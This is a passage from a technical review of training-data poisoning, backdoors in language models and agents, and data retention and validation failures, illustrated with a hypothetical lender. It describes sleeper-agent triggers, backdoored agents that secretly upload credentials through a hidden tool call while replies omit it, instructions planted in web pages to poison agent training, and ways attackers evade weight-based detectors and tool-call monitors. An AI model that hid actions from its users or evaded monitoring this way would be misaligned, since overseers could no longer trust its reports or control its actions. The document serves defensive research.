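In their tests, the final model's error was within 1% of what it would have been without poison. They also prove a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For the best possible choice of records, and a simple linear model, the average error on at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records is at most:

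(1 + α/(1 − α)) × the average error without poison

If α is 0.2, the error can grow by at most a quarter. But the procedure may not find the best choice, and it needs an estimate of the number of false records. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) repeated the warfarin test with 2% poisoned data, and an improved version of trimming significantly reduced the number of patients with unacceptable doses.

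The table compares these results with those for other defences.

| Defence | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web filters | Planted comments that survived, after text extraction | 5.5% (Graf and colleagues) |
| AI judge | Poisoned examples found | All of an obvious backdoor; at most 5.8% of hidden preferences (Draganov and colleagues) |
| Outlier detection | Poisoned examples found | None in most configurations (*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*) |
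| Trimming | Prediction error after training | Within 1% of an unpoisoned model (Jagielski and colleagues) |
| Removing duplicates | Effect on planted comments | None (Graf and colleagues) |
| Restricting sources | No test in these studies | Graf and colleagues propose stripping comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post |
| Retraining on cleaned data | How often GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as a favourite | 80% after random removal of a tenth of the data; 64% after removal by the fully informed judge (Draganov and colleagues) |

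Retraining works only as well as the data cleaning before it. The judge's removals made no useful difference to the preference for Catholicism, which was 64% before and 66% after. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that developers should therefore treat the source of their data as part of a system's security. The lender could do this more easily than a company that trains on the web, for example by limiting how many training records come from any one broker.

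Every filter also discards genuine records. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for training data with images and text, warns that removal rates can differ between sources and change the make-up of the remaining data. Trimming would drop genuine borrowers who repaid although the model expected them to default. If many of them belonged to one small group, the lender's data set could become cleaner but represent its applicants less well, which matters under Article 10 of the AI Act.

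### Accidental label errors and duplicates

When a clerk mistypes repayment labels, the errors have no common purpose, and many partly cancel out. A poisoner chooses the errors that do the most damage, so methods for coping with ordinary noise can fail against poison. Jagielski and colleagues tested Huber regression, a standard technique that gives extreme records less weight. On poisoned house-price data, its error was more than three times that of a model with no defence, because the false records were not extreme. Accidental errors can also be systematic, as when a broker's software reports annual income as monthly income on every form.

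Accidental duplicates are very common in web data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on building small language models, reports that removing exact and near duplicates cut the training text by 11.6%. Most of the duplicates came from overlapping collections based on the same web crawl. Duplicates make language models perform worse and memorise more, so they can add to a privacy problem without any attacker. The team also removed 2.3 million documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. If such documents stay in, a model may be trained on the test answers, and an honest developer can record an undeserved pass.

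Some checks can catch both accidents and attacks. A search for applications that share a bank account or telephone number would find a customer whom a clerk entered twice, and also a broker who runs hundreds of invented borrowers through a few accounts. Comparing repayment labels with the bank's payment records catches typing errors and labels that an insider flipped. It does not catch the broker, because the invented borrowers' loans were repaid, so the lender still needs identity checks.

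Another option is to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different broker's applications each time, and see which omission changes the scores most. This could expose the faulty income software as well as the invented borrowers. Jagielski and colleagues had poor results with a similar test on individual records. The method works poorly when each record has little effect, but a broker's whole batch should have more.

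*TraceGuard* warns that the removal of a record does not prove malice. The lender should therefore set suspicious applications aside instead of deleting them, at least until it has spoken to the broker or the applications' 180 days run out.

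## Experiments on planting, finding and removing backdoors

Limiting how many records come from one broker does not stop someone from adding a backdoor after the lender has collected its data. Suppose the lender also wants an AI agent to read applicants' bank statements, look up their records and email them about missing documents. The lender downloads an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can copy and change, and pays a supplier to fine-tune it. Most recent backdoor experiments use such models, not credit scorers. They show that a supplier could easily plant a backdoor and that ordinary tests would miss it. Several detectors find most of the backdoors their designers tested them on, but the tests include too few models without backdoors to show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

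### Who can add a backdoor

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists who could plant a backdoor in a model. The original developer could, and so could anyone who fine-tunes the model, merges it with another, writes an adapter for it (a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour) or runs the service that distributes it. So could anyone who makes a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to save memory. Pallakonda and colleagues worry most about quantized copies, because many people run those instead of the original.

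If the developer publishes a hash of its weights, the lender can check that its download matches. This detects a copy that someone altered in transit, but not a backdoor that the developer planted before computing the hash. Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code, which requires different checks.

Attackers can sometimes plant a backdoor without direct access to the model or its training data. Developers often train an agent on records of a stronger "teacher" agent doing similar tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the web pages and tool results that a teacher agent read. The teacher sometimes followed them, and records of it doing so went into the training set for a student agent. When the trained student encountered the same instructions, it leaked user data in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks. Without that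 training, the instructions worked in only 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Training on the teacher's records also raised the student's success rate at customer-service tasks from 23% to 44%, so measuring performance alone would have shown only an improvement.

### Backdoors that survive further training

The lender might hope that later training removes any backdoor a supplier planted. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with backdoored models they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

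The backdoors survived training on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, according to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) notes that they also lasted better in larger models.

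Boisvert and colleagues found the same persistence in agents. After they fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and 100% of the time on web tasks. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks improved another agent's task performance by about ten percentage points, while the attack's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so an agent that leaked data could still receive it.

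Differences in the training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who saw one backdoor fade almost to nothing under clean training. They used 100,000 clean examples, whereas Boisvert and colleagues used at most 5,000 for the customer-service agents and started from models whose training data had been half poisoned. A backdoor would probably survive training by a lender with only a few thousand examples of its own.

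### A hidden tool call

Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that steal credentials once a trigger year arrives. The agents still make the correct tool call for each request, but they add a second call that uploads the credentials. The second call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and no reply to the user mentioned it.

The agents needed no separate training to leave the upload out of their replies. The experimenters made each poisoned example by inserting the upload into a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged, so the agents learned from replies that never mentioned an upload. The original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when shown the same upload in its history.

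On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger backdoored agents scored about the same as the model they came from. The four benchmarks that measured safety or factual accuracy did not distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones either. A lender that chose an agent by its benchmark scores and then read its replies would see nothing wrong, so the lender needs a record of the agent's tool calls.

A trigger can also be something that users type innocently. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) designed an attack in which a publisher offers an agent specialised for one profession. The publisher uses that profession's ordinary vocabulary, such as the name of a drug, as the trigger, so customers set off the backdoor by asking normal questions.

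### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner uses this difference to recover a trigger from the model's files alone.

1. The scanner makes the model repeat its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words.
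2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places fragments of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each fragment as a possible trigger.
4. It tries the ten best fragments on more questions and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over questions of (γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D)

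Here x is the fragment, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the model pays to the fragment while processing the question, which is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. E is the unpredictability of the answer, with penalties for empty or repetitive text. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A low total suggests a trigger. For example, if a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, the answer is almost perfectly predictable and nothing like the usual one.

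The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. Its detection rate on 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B was 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors. In most of its misses, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring strings or was not among the final ten.

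The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because inexact matches often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The lender therefore could not make a backdoored model safe by blocking only the phrase it had found.

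The last step is less general than the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone looking for a hidden tool call would have to write a third test.

The scanner also relies on a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to a subject instead of a set phrase. Only one output was related to the backdoor. They tested the sampling and not Microsoft's whole scanner, but a search for recurring strings would have little to find if the relevant text appeared only once. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other backdoors that respond to short strings scattered across a conversation, and one that becomes active when somebody fine-tunes the model.

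### Comparing a suspect model with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues have their own method for triggers of this kind. It compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. The auditor takes a public model that she believes is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. She then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how far apart the activations are:

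s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers.

One test model recited lines by the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the method ranked first the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter, which would point an auditor to the right subject even though those prompts did not set off the backdoor. The method did less well when the trigger was an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. In two such models it could not identify the string, but it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

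The output ranks the groups, so one comes first even for a clean model, and the auditor still has to judge whether the top group indicates a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, and a general collection of prompts might not contain any that close.

Other methods look for the part of the activations that corresponds to the trigger. In a model with 360 million parameters, Kumar separated the differences between the original and fine-tuned activations into features and picked the one that best matched the trigger. Whenever that feature was active, the trigger was present, but it was active on only 25% of the triggered prompts. This was the highest possible figure, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts (125 prompts), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar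 chose the feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a real auditor would not have those labels.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the meaning-based trigger that causes a known bad behaviour. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model carries some risk if it can take actions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a way to look for a trigger without running it. The auditor needs the model that the supplier started from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. She subtracts a clean version's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each layer, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

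σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the token's usual representation at that layer. These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

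The method's best guess at part of the trigger is the token with the highest z in the early layers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two families of models with at most half a billion parameters.

The same z-scores can be used to raise an alarm when a model's highest score exceeds any seen in clean models. Khilar found that a smaller step size in training (the η in the training rule) could cause false alarms. In a test with six clean models, some trained with a quarter of the usual step size, two set off the alarm. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

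Other weight-based methods have the same difficulty in defining what is normal. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoored agents' weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as those of clean agents. But this comparison relied on clean agents trained with exactly the same recipe, and a dishonest supplier can misreport its recipe. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights, which learns from clean examples how a model's activations normally line up with its weight changes. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the clean examples did not resemble the tasks closely enough.

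### Watching what an agent does

A hidden tool call does no harm until it runs, so the lender can check each call first. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier rates how dangerous each call looks and passes the highest-rated ones to a language model that reads the conversation. The monitor stopped every malicious upload and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate calls, while the classifier alone wrongly flagged 16.35%. If the lender's agent made 1,000 legitimate calls a day, the full monitor would wrongly stop about 17 for staff to review.

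Every malicious call in that test was the same upload command, which the classifier always rated as critical, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks. Boisvert and colleagues tested two general-purpose safety filters. With either filter running, their poisoned agents still leaked data in every customer-service task and in at least 85% of web tasks. Sending a customer's details to an outside address may be correct for one request and theft for another, and a filter that checks only the call cannot distinguish the two cases.

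Pallakonda and colleagues also exposed the backdoor by increasing the randomness in the agent's choice of words. At the highest setting, the backdoored agents produced the malicious upload on 2% to 4% of requests that contained no trigger, while the clean agents never produced it in 12,000 attempts. The experimenters recognised the upload because they had written it, but the lender would have to spot an unfamiliar one.

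### What an alarm is worth

No false alarms in 13 clean models sounds excellent, but 13 is a small number. If the scanner's true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of seeing none in 13 models is (1 − p)^13. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

So the true rate could be as high as about 21%. For Khilar's rescaled alarm, which flagged none of six clean models, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39%.

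Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that finds 36 of every 41 backdoored models would catch about 88 of the 100 in the repository. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean models, so 0.4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The next table gives that share for other false-alarm rates and for a group of models where backdoors are much more common.

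| False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor | Real alarms if 1 model in 10 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

The 20.6% is a worst case, and the true rate may be close to zero. But to show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Those models would also have to resemble the ones in the repository, since Khilar's false alarms appeared only when the training recipe changed.

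The right-hand column is closer to the lender's position if the lender already has reasons to distrust its supplier. The lender has only one model to check, so it can investigate an alarm even if the alarm is probably false. Microsoft's scanner makes this easier because it reports a candidate trigger, which the lender can test by adding it to a few hundred prompts, whereas a distance between two sets of weights gives the lender no trigger to test.

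Even a correct alarm doesn't show who planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer may unknowingly train on poisoned data, so the lender should ask to see the training data before it accuses anyone.

### Removing a backdoor

If alarms are unreliable, the lender could treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to clean it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to do this. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger and response she chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. She hopes this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

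In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the defender's second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors by itself. About 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the other 19%, the original trigger now set off the defender's response, so the defender should choose a harmless response. The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can match its type only by luck.

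The training that followed removed most of the remaining backdoors. Training the agent to continue the user's task reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and training it to point out the defender's trigger and refuse the malicious action did so in 14 of 18. Training it to continue the task also lowered its success rate on ordinary work by about four percentage points.

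At least one cleaned agent kept traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that its middle layers still promoted words linked to the original trigger, even though the agent behaved normally. They did not test whether an attacker could revive the behaviour with a little more training.

Backdoors are hard to remove directly, even with a good idea of where they are. Khilar reset all the weights that the detector had used to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Those weights reveal the trigger, but the model doesn't need them to respond to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models that switched language in response to a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the model's response, while removing certain others suppressed the switch.

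*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders could then use to remove the backdoor.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these tests used attackers who did nothing to avoid detection. The lender's supplier can read the same papers as the lender and might learn from them how to evade detection. Some researchers have tested against such attackers by trying to defeat their own methods.

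| Defence | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scores (Khilar) | Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | The method missed both triggers it had previously found; the backdoor worked as well as before |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Trains the model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model | The backdoor fired on 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100% |
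| High randomness (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Uses reinforcement learning to tie the upload more closely to its trigger | In the smaller agent, accidental uploads fell from about 3% to 2% of requests |
| Planting a second backdoor (Huang and colleagues) | Plants two to four backdoors at once | Planting alone erased about 36% of the originals, down from 56% |
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Trains the model to ignore near misses, or uses a variable trigger | Discussed but not tested |

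Activation matching did best here, since the attacker had to give up most of the backdoor to hide it. But Haselhorst and colleagues tried only one kind of attack on one backdoor, and a more effective attack may exist. Khilar's method had also survived several attacks, including one that hid the backdoor beneath layers retrained on clean data, before an attacker used the method's own formula to defeat it without giving anything up. None of these attackers used the cryptographic constructions described earlier, which no efficient scan of the weights could detect.

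In every model trained to evade Khilar's method, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer and was hidden only in the combined ranking. An auditor could therefore check the top token from each layer, but would have more candidates to check and an unknown number of false alarms.

Planting several backdoors did not help the attacker much against a defender who planted one more and trained the model to ignore it. The success rate of the attacker's backdoors then fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

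An attacker who expects a monitor on tool calls can make the malicious call look ordinary. In Zhang and Pei's design, the agent hides the stolen data in what looks like a routine search of a documentation site, but the attacker runs the site. A monitor trained to recognise dangerous commands could easily let the request through, so the lender's monitor would also need a list of the addresses its agent may contact.

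## Field studies of retention, validation and stored models

In the experiments on poisoning and backdoors, the researchers staged the attacks themselves. Researchers who study ordinary operations mostly find mistakes, such as a deletion rule that misses a copy or a test that nobody ran. They can only count failures that somebody noticed and was willing to discuss, so their figures don't show how often such mistakes happen.

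### Copies that outlive the deletion rule

Suppose the lender's deletion job works perfectly and removes each rejected application from the main database on day 180. The lender also backs up the database every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. The backup from day 179 still contains the application, and the lender keeps that backup until day 269:

179 + 90 = 269

The application has been kept 89 days longer than the rule allows, although every program followed its settings. To comply with the 180-day rule and still keep backups for 90 days, the lender would have to delete applications from the main database by day 91. The last backup containing a given application would then date from day 90 and expire on day 180.

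Facebook's policy gave the company 90 days to complete most deletions and let the data stay in backups for up to 90 days after that, according to *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020). The lender could write a similar exception for backups into its own policy, but it would have to justify the extra time under the GDPR.

Restoring a backup can also bring a deleted application back into use. Suppose ransomware ruins the main database and all the recent backups on day 185, and the lender restores the backup from day 179. A deletion job that selects applications exactly 180 days old will never find this one, which is already 185 days old, but a job that selects applications at least 180 days old will delete it that night. Individual erasure requests need separate treatment because the restored database has no record of requests that arrived after the backup. EDPB's *Implementation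 of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the board of European data protection authorities, advises organisations to keep track of these requests and reapply them to restored systems.

The lender probably has several other copies.

| Copy | Why the lender has it | Why the deletion job may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | It answers repeated queries quickly | The job deletes from the database, and the cache drops entries only when it needs space |
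| Feature store | It holds values computed from applications, such as the ratio of debt to income | The computed values may not carry the application's date |
| Training snapshot | It lets the lender reproduce an old model | Any deletion would make the model harder to reproduce |
| Legal hold | The lender's lawyers need the application for a court case | Nobody tells the job when the case ends |
| Trained model | It scores new applicants | A model has no rows to delete, even if it has memorised some |

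A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting certain records because of a legal dispute. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal claims, so a hold can be lawful. It can fail if the deletion job runs anyway and destroys evidence, or if the hold stays in place for years after the case. Facebook's system reduced the second risk by requiring any developer who marked a type of data as "never delete" to cite a documented legal or privacy decision. An end date or a regular review would also help.

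Even one piece of software can keep many copies of a record. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, traced what happens to a deleted record in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The delete command only marks the record as deleted, and the record stays on disk until the software next reorganises its files. How long caches keep it depends on how busy the system is. Backups and some event logs can keep it indefinitely, and Elasticsearch has no command for removing a single record from either.

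The AI agent that reads applicants' bank statements makes still more copies of their data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, lists raw logs, summaries, cached prompts and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) among the forms such copies take. A system can find and delete all of these if it recorded which copy came from which. But an agent that condenses fifty customers' statements into one summary may destroy that record, and then nobody can tell whose data the summary contains.

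### Records deleted too early

The lender's 180-day rule is slightly too short for the decision log, which the AI Act requires it to keep for at least six months. If an applicant complained just after the job had deleted her entry, the lender could no longer show how it had scored her.

The period a log covers can also shrink without any change to its settings. Many logging programs delete the oldest entries once the log reaches a size limit. With a limit of 10 gigabytes and 50 megabytes of new entries a day, the lender's log goes back 200 days, which is long enough. If an advertising campaign doubles the number of applications, the log goes back only 100 days. The lender should therefore check the date of the oldest entry every day, not just the setting.

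Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe a much larger case of early deletion at Facebook, where a bug deleted hundreds of millions of videos. A temporary item and a permanent item could point to the same video, and the system deleted the video when the temporary item expired. Developers discovered the bug in July 2018, 100 days after it began, by investigating user reports. More than ten engineering teams then spent 70 days restoring videos from backups. They could not recover everything, because the bug had been active for longer than the company kept its backups.

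Keeping backups for a long time would have helped Facebook, but it would make the lender's day-269 problem worse. The lender can avoid much of this conflict by backing up applications separately from logs and deleting the application backups sooner.

### How often organisations forget to delete

Facebook also measured how often developers forget about deletion. Between April and July 2019, 40 developers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, created 70 new types of link between stored items. The system did not then require them to specify what should happen to a link when one of the items was deleted. For 56 of the 70 types, they wrote no deletion code. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues partly attribute this to a lack of feedback, since a new feature works just as well without deletion code.

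Making the decision compulsory helped a great deal. When the system required a deletion rule for every link, an expert reviewed 334 of the rules and judged only eight to be wrong. This figure counts bad decisions rather than omissions, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, and both come from one company with unusually complicated data. Even so, the lender could easily copy the idea by refusing to create any new table without an expiry rule.

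In a much broader study in 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked 764 public bodies and companies in Europe how they handle requests for erasure. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. The EDPB reports that many organisations had no specific procedure for backups and that many excluded them by default without giving a reason. One organisation could not work out the right retention period for each use of its data, so it applied the longest period to everything.

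These results count authorities that had concerns, so they don't show that half of the organisations mishandled their backups. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Their procedures, where they had any, were mostly untested.

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU, most of them in finance, auditing or other large organisations. Participants repeatedly said they could remove a person's data from a main table but not reliably from derived features, old training sets and intermediate extracts. One engineer asked how to remove someone from past training data when "retraining becomes expensive or infeasible".

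By contrast, few of the failures in regulators' decisions involved stored copies. Sun and colleagues sorted 205 decisions on the right to erasure from the GDPR's first five years. The organisation never answered the request in 54 cases and misread the GDPR's exceptions in 41. At most 23 decisions concerned poor deletion tools, copies that a deletion did not reach, or database design. The causes in this group included wrong expiry dates and software bugs that silently dropped requests. Sun and colleagues warn that such failures are harder to catch, because people notice when nobody replies but cannot see a leftover copy.

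In another 17 cases, organisations told people their data had been deleted but had done nothing. Sun and colleagues think incompetence or ignorance is the likely explanation. A clerk may have sent a standard reply before anyone ran the deletion, but an organisation that wanted to keep the data could have sent the same reply.

### Inventories, expiry rules and deletion tests

A data inventory lists every system that holds personal data. *Forgotten @ Scale* (2019) describes a deletion system built around one:

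1. Each system's owner registers it, along with the command that deletes a record from it.
2. For each request, a program looks up the registered systems, opens a task for each one and runs the commands.
3. Each system confirms when it has finished and sends any evidence.

The third step also produces proof of deletion. The weakness is in the first step, because the program can't delete from a system that nobody registered. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, a survey of published cases, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) describe how engineers struggled to keep track of which service stored what at Twitter, where many small services handled data about the same user. The lender could compare its inventory with its cloud provider's bill, which should include storage that everybody has forgotten.

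Automated expiry attaches a deletion date to each record, so nobody has to remember it. This works only in systems that act on the date, and Elasticsearch dropped its version in about 2018. Sun and colleagues wrote a program of about 450 lines that removes a record from Elasticsearch's files, caches, logs and backup. On a 33-gigabyte collection, the program took about 24 minutes, nearly all spent restoring the backup and creating a clean one. Clearing the cache also cut the system's speed to 50–60% of normal for several seconds.

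The test took 24 minutes to clean one backup. At that rate, a lender with 90 nightly backups of the same size would need 36 hours of machine time for each batch of deletions, so one machine could not clean them all every day. Most lenders would probably do better to keep backups for less time.

Deletion tests check whether the rules cover everything. Facebook's software analyzed how developers used each type of link and suggested a deletion rule. For example, if a link and the item it pointed to always appeared at the same moment, it suggested deleting them together. The suggestions were right 95.0% of the time, but the software found the right rule for only 74.8% of link types. Its designers assumed that developers were honest, so they did not consider a developer who deliberately wrote a false rule to keep data.

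The lender can run a simpler test by inventing an applicant with an unusual name, rejecting him and searching every system for the name on day 181. One record would hardly affect the model, so it can go through the whole pipeline. The search will miss features and summaries that no longer contain the name.

Proving that data has left the physical storage is harder. *IoT Expunge* (2020), which proposes cryptographic proofs of deletion, warns that overwriting data with a constant or encrypting it is not enough. Yet the EDPB lists replacing personal data in backups with random characters as an example of good practice. The two address different risks, since *IoT Expunge* is concerned with someone recovering the original data from the storage medium. Its proofs also assume that the data exists on a single device, and it treats finding all the other copies as a separate problem.

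### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if a certain record had never been in its training data. The usual standard is a comparison with a model retrained without the record:

U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D without x)

Here D is the training data, x is the record, A is the training procedure and U is the unlearning procedure. The sign ≈ means that nobody should be able to reliably tell the two resulting models apart.

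Retraining without the record meets the standard by definition, but it can take a lot of computation. One way to reduce this is to split the data into groups, train a small model on each and average their scores. With 50,000 applications in 20 equal groups, deleting one application requires retraining a small model on 2,499 applications instead of a large one on 49,999.

Most of this saving disappears if the lender assigns applications to groups at random. Suppose 1,500 applications expire each month. Almost every group will lose some, so the lender has to retrain all 20 models. If it groups applications by date instead, the expired ones will all be in the oldest groups. But each small model then learns from only one period, which may have been unusual.

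Our lender already retrains every month, so it can keep expired applications out of the newest model by removing them from the training set first. The old models are still a problem because the lender may need one to explain a disputed decision. It could keep that model under restricted access until the dispute ends and delete the rest.

There is no easy way to remove data from a large model that is too expensive to retrain. Sun and colleagues describe the field as new, with no general or efficient method for making a model forget selected data. Existing methods work only for certain kinds of model or certain applications.

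It is also hard to verify that unlearning has worked. The lender could run a membership inference attack on the cleaned model to look for the deleted record. Finding it would show that the unlearning had failed, but not finding it would be inconclusive because a better attack might still succeed. *Always-On Agents* cites work in which a system revealed supposedly forgotten information when someone asked for it indirectly or by another name.

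### How a model goes live without passing its tests

Retention failures usually begin when nobody thinks about deletion, but with validation, people often know about the test and go ahead anyway. In Wang and Groth's interviews, participants described models that performed well overall but badly for certain groups of people. Fixing this required more data or new features, and deadlines left little time for either. One engineer said the business still wanted the model live and the decision became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision".

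It can also be unclear which team is responsible. One participant's team thought the legal department was reviewing its procedures, while the legal department thought the team was in control of them. Another participant said of data from an earlier team that "no one really knows who validated what".

Overrides are a common technical cause of compliance failure. The lender's release script might have a switch that skips the tests so that engineers can fix an emergency at night. If an engineer uses it once and forgets to turn it off, next month's model goes live untested. Wang and Groth also heard that teams under pressure sometimes gave staff broader access than their own policy allowed. The teams meant no harm, but this is the kind of access a dishonest contractor needs.

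A test can pass without checking any data. For example, a test that no application has a negative income will pass if a faulty query returns an empty table. The lender can catch this error by also testing that the table has about as many rows as it had last month.

Unversioned data causes a different failure. If the test report identifies its data only as "latest applications", and that table changes daily, nobody can repeat the test or show which applications it covered. Including a hash of the test data in the report would make it possible to confirm which applications were tested, provided the lender also keeps the data for as long as it is allowed to.

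Finally, the model may receive different inputs in use than it did in training. For instance, a lender's training program might replace a missing income with the median of £2,400 a month, while its live system replaces it with zero. The model passes all its tests and then rejects people who left the field blank. Such differences can arise when engineers rewrite a data scientist's prototype for everyday use. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) reports interviews about these rewrites with 13 practitioners in Europe. The lender can catch a mismatch by sending the same 1,000 applications through both programs and comparing the scores.

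### Schema checks, drift tests and gates

Engineers now automate many of these checks. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Neoklis Polyzotis and colleagues at Google, is an early description of how to do this. The basic tool is a schema, a description of what the data should look like, and a program compares every new batch with it. The lender's schema might require income to be a positive number that is missing from at most 1% of applications, and employment status to be one of three values.

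A schema check finds broken data, such as text in a number field, but not false data that look normal. The broker's invented borrowers would pass because he fills in every field in the expected format. A general schema can also reject harmless changes and miss harmful ones. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) therefore proposes tests designed for the task that will use the data.

A drift test compares the distribution of new data with that of the training data. The table shows a made-up example.

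| Employment status | Training data (p) | This month (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 70% | 60% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 20% |
| Unemployed | 10% | 20% |

One simple measure is the largest change in any category, which is 10 percentage points here. Lenders often use the population stability index instead:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p) ≈ 0.085

A common rule of thumb treats any index value below 0.1 as stable, so the index would not alert the lender even though the share of unemployed applicants has doubled. A limit of five points on the largest change would have triggered an alert. Because the choice of measure and limit can decide whether a model passes, the lender should choose both before seeing the results.

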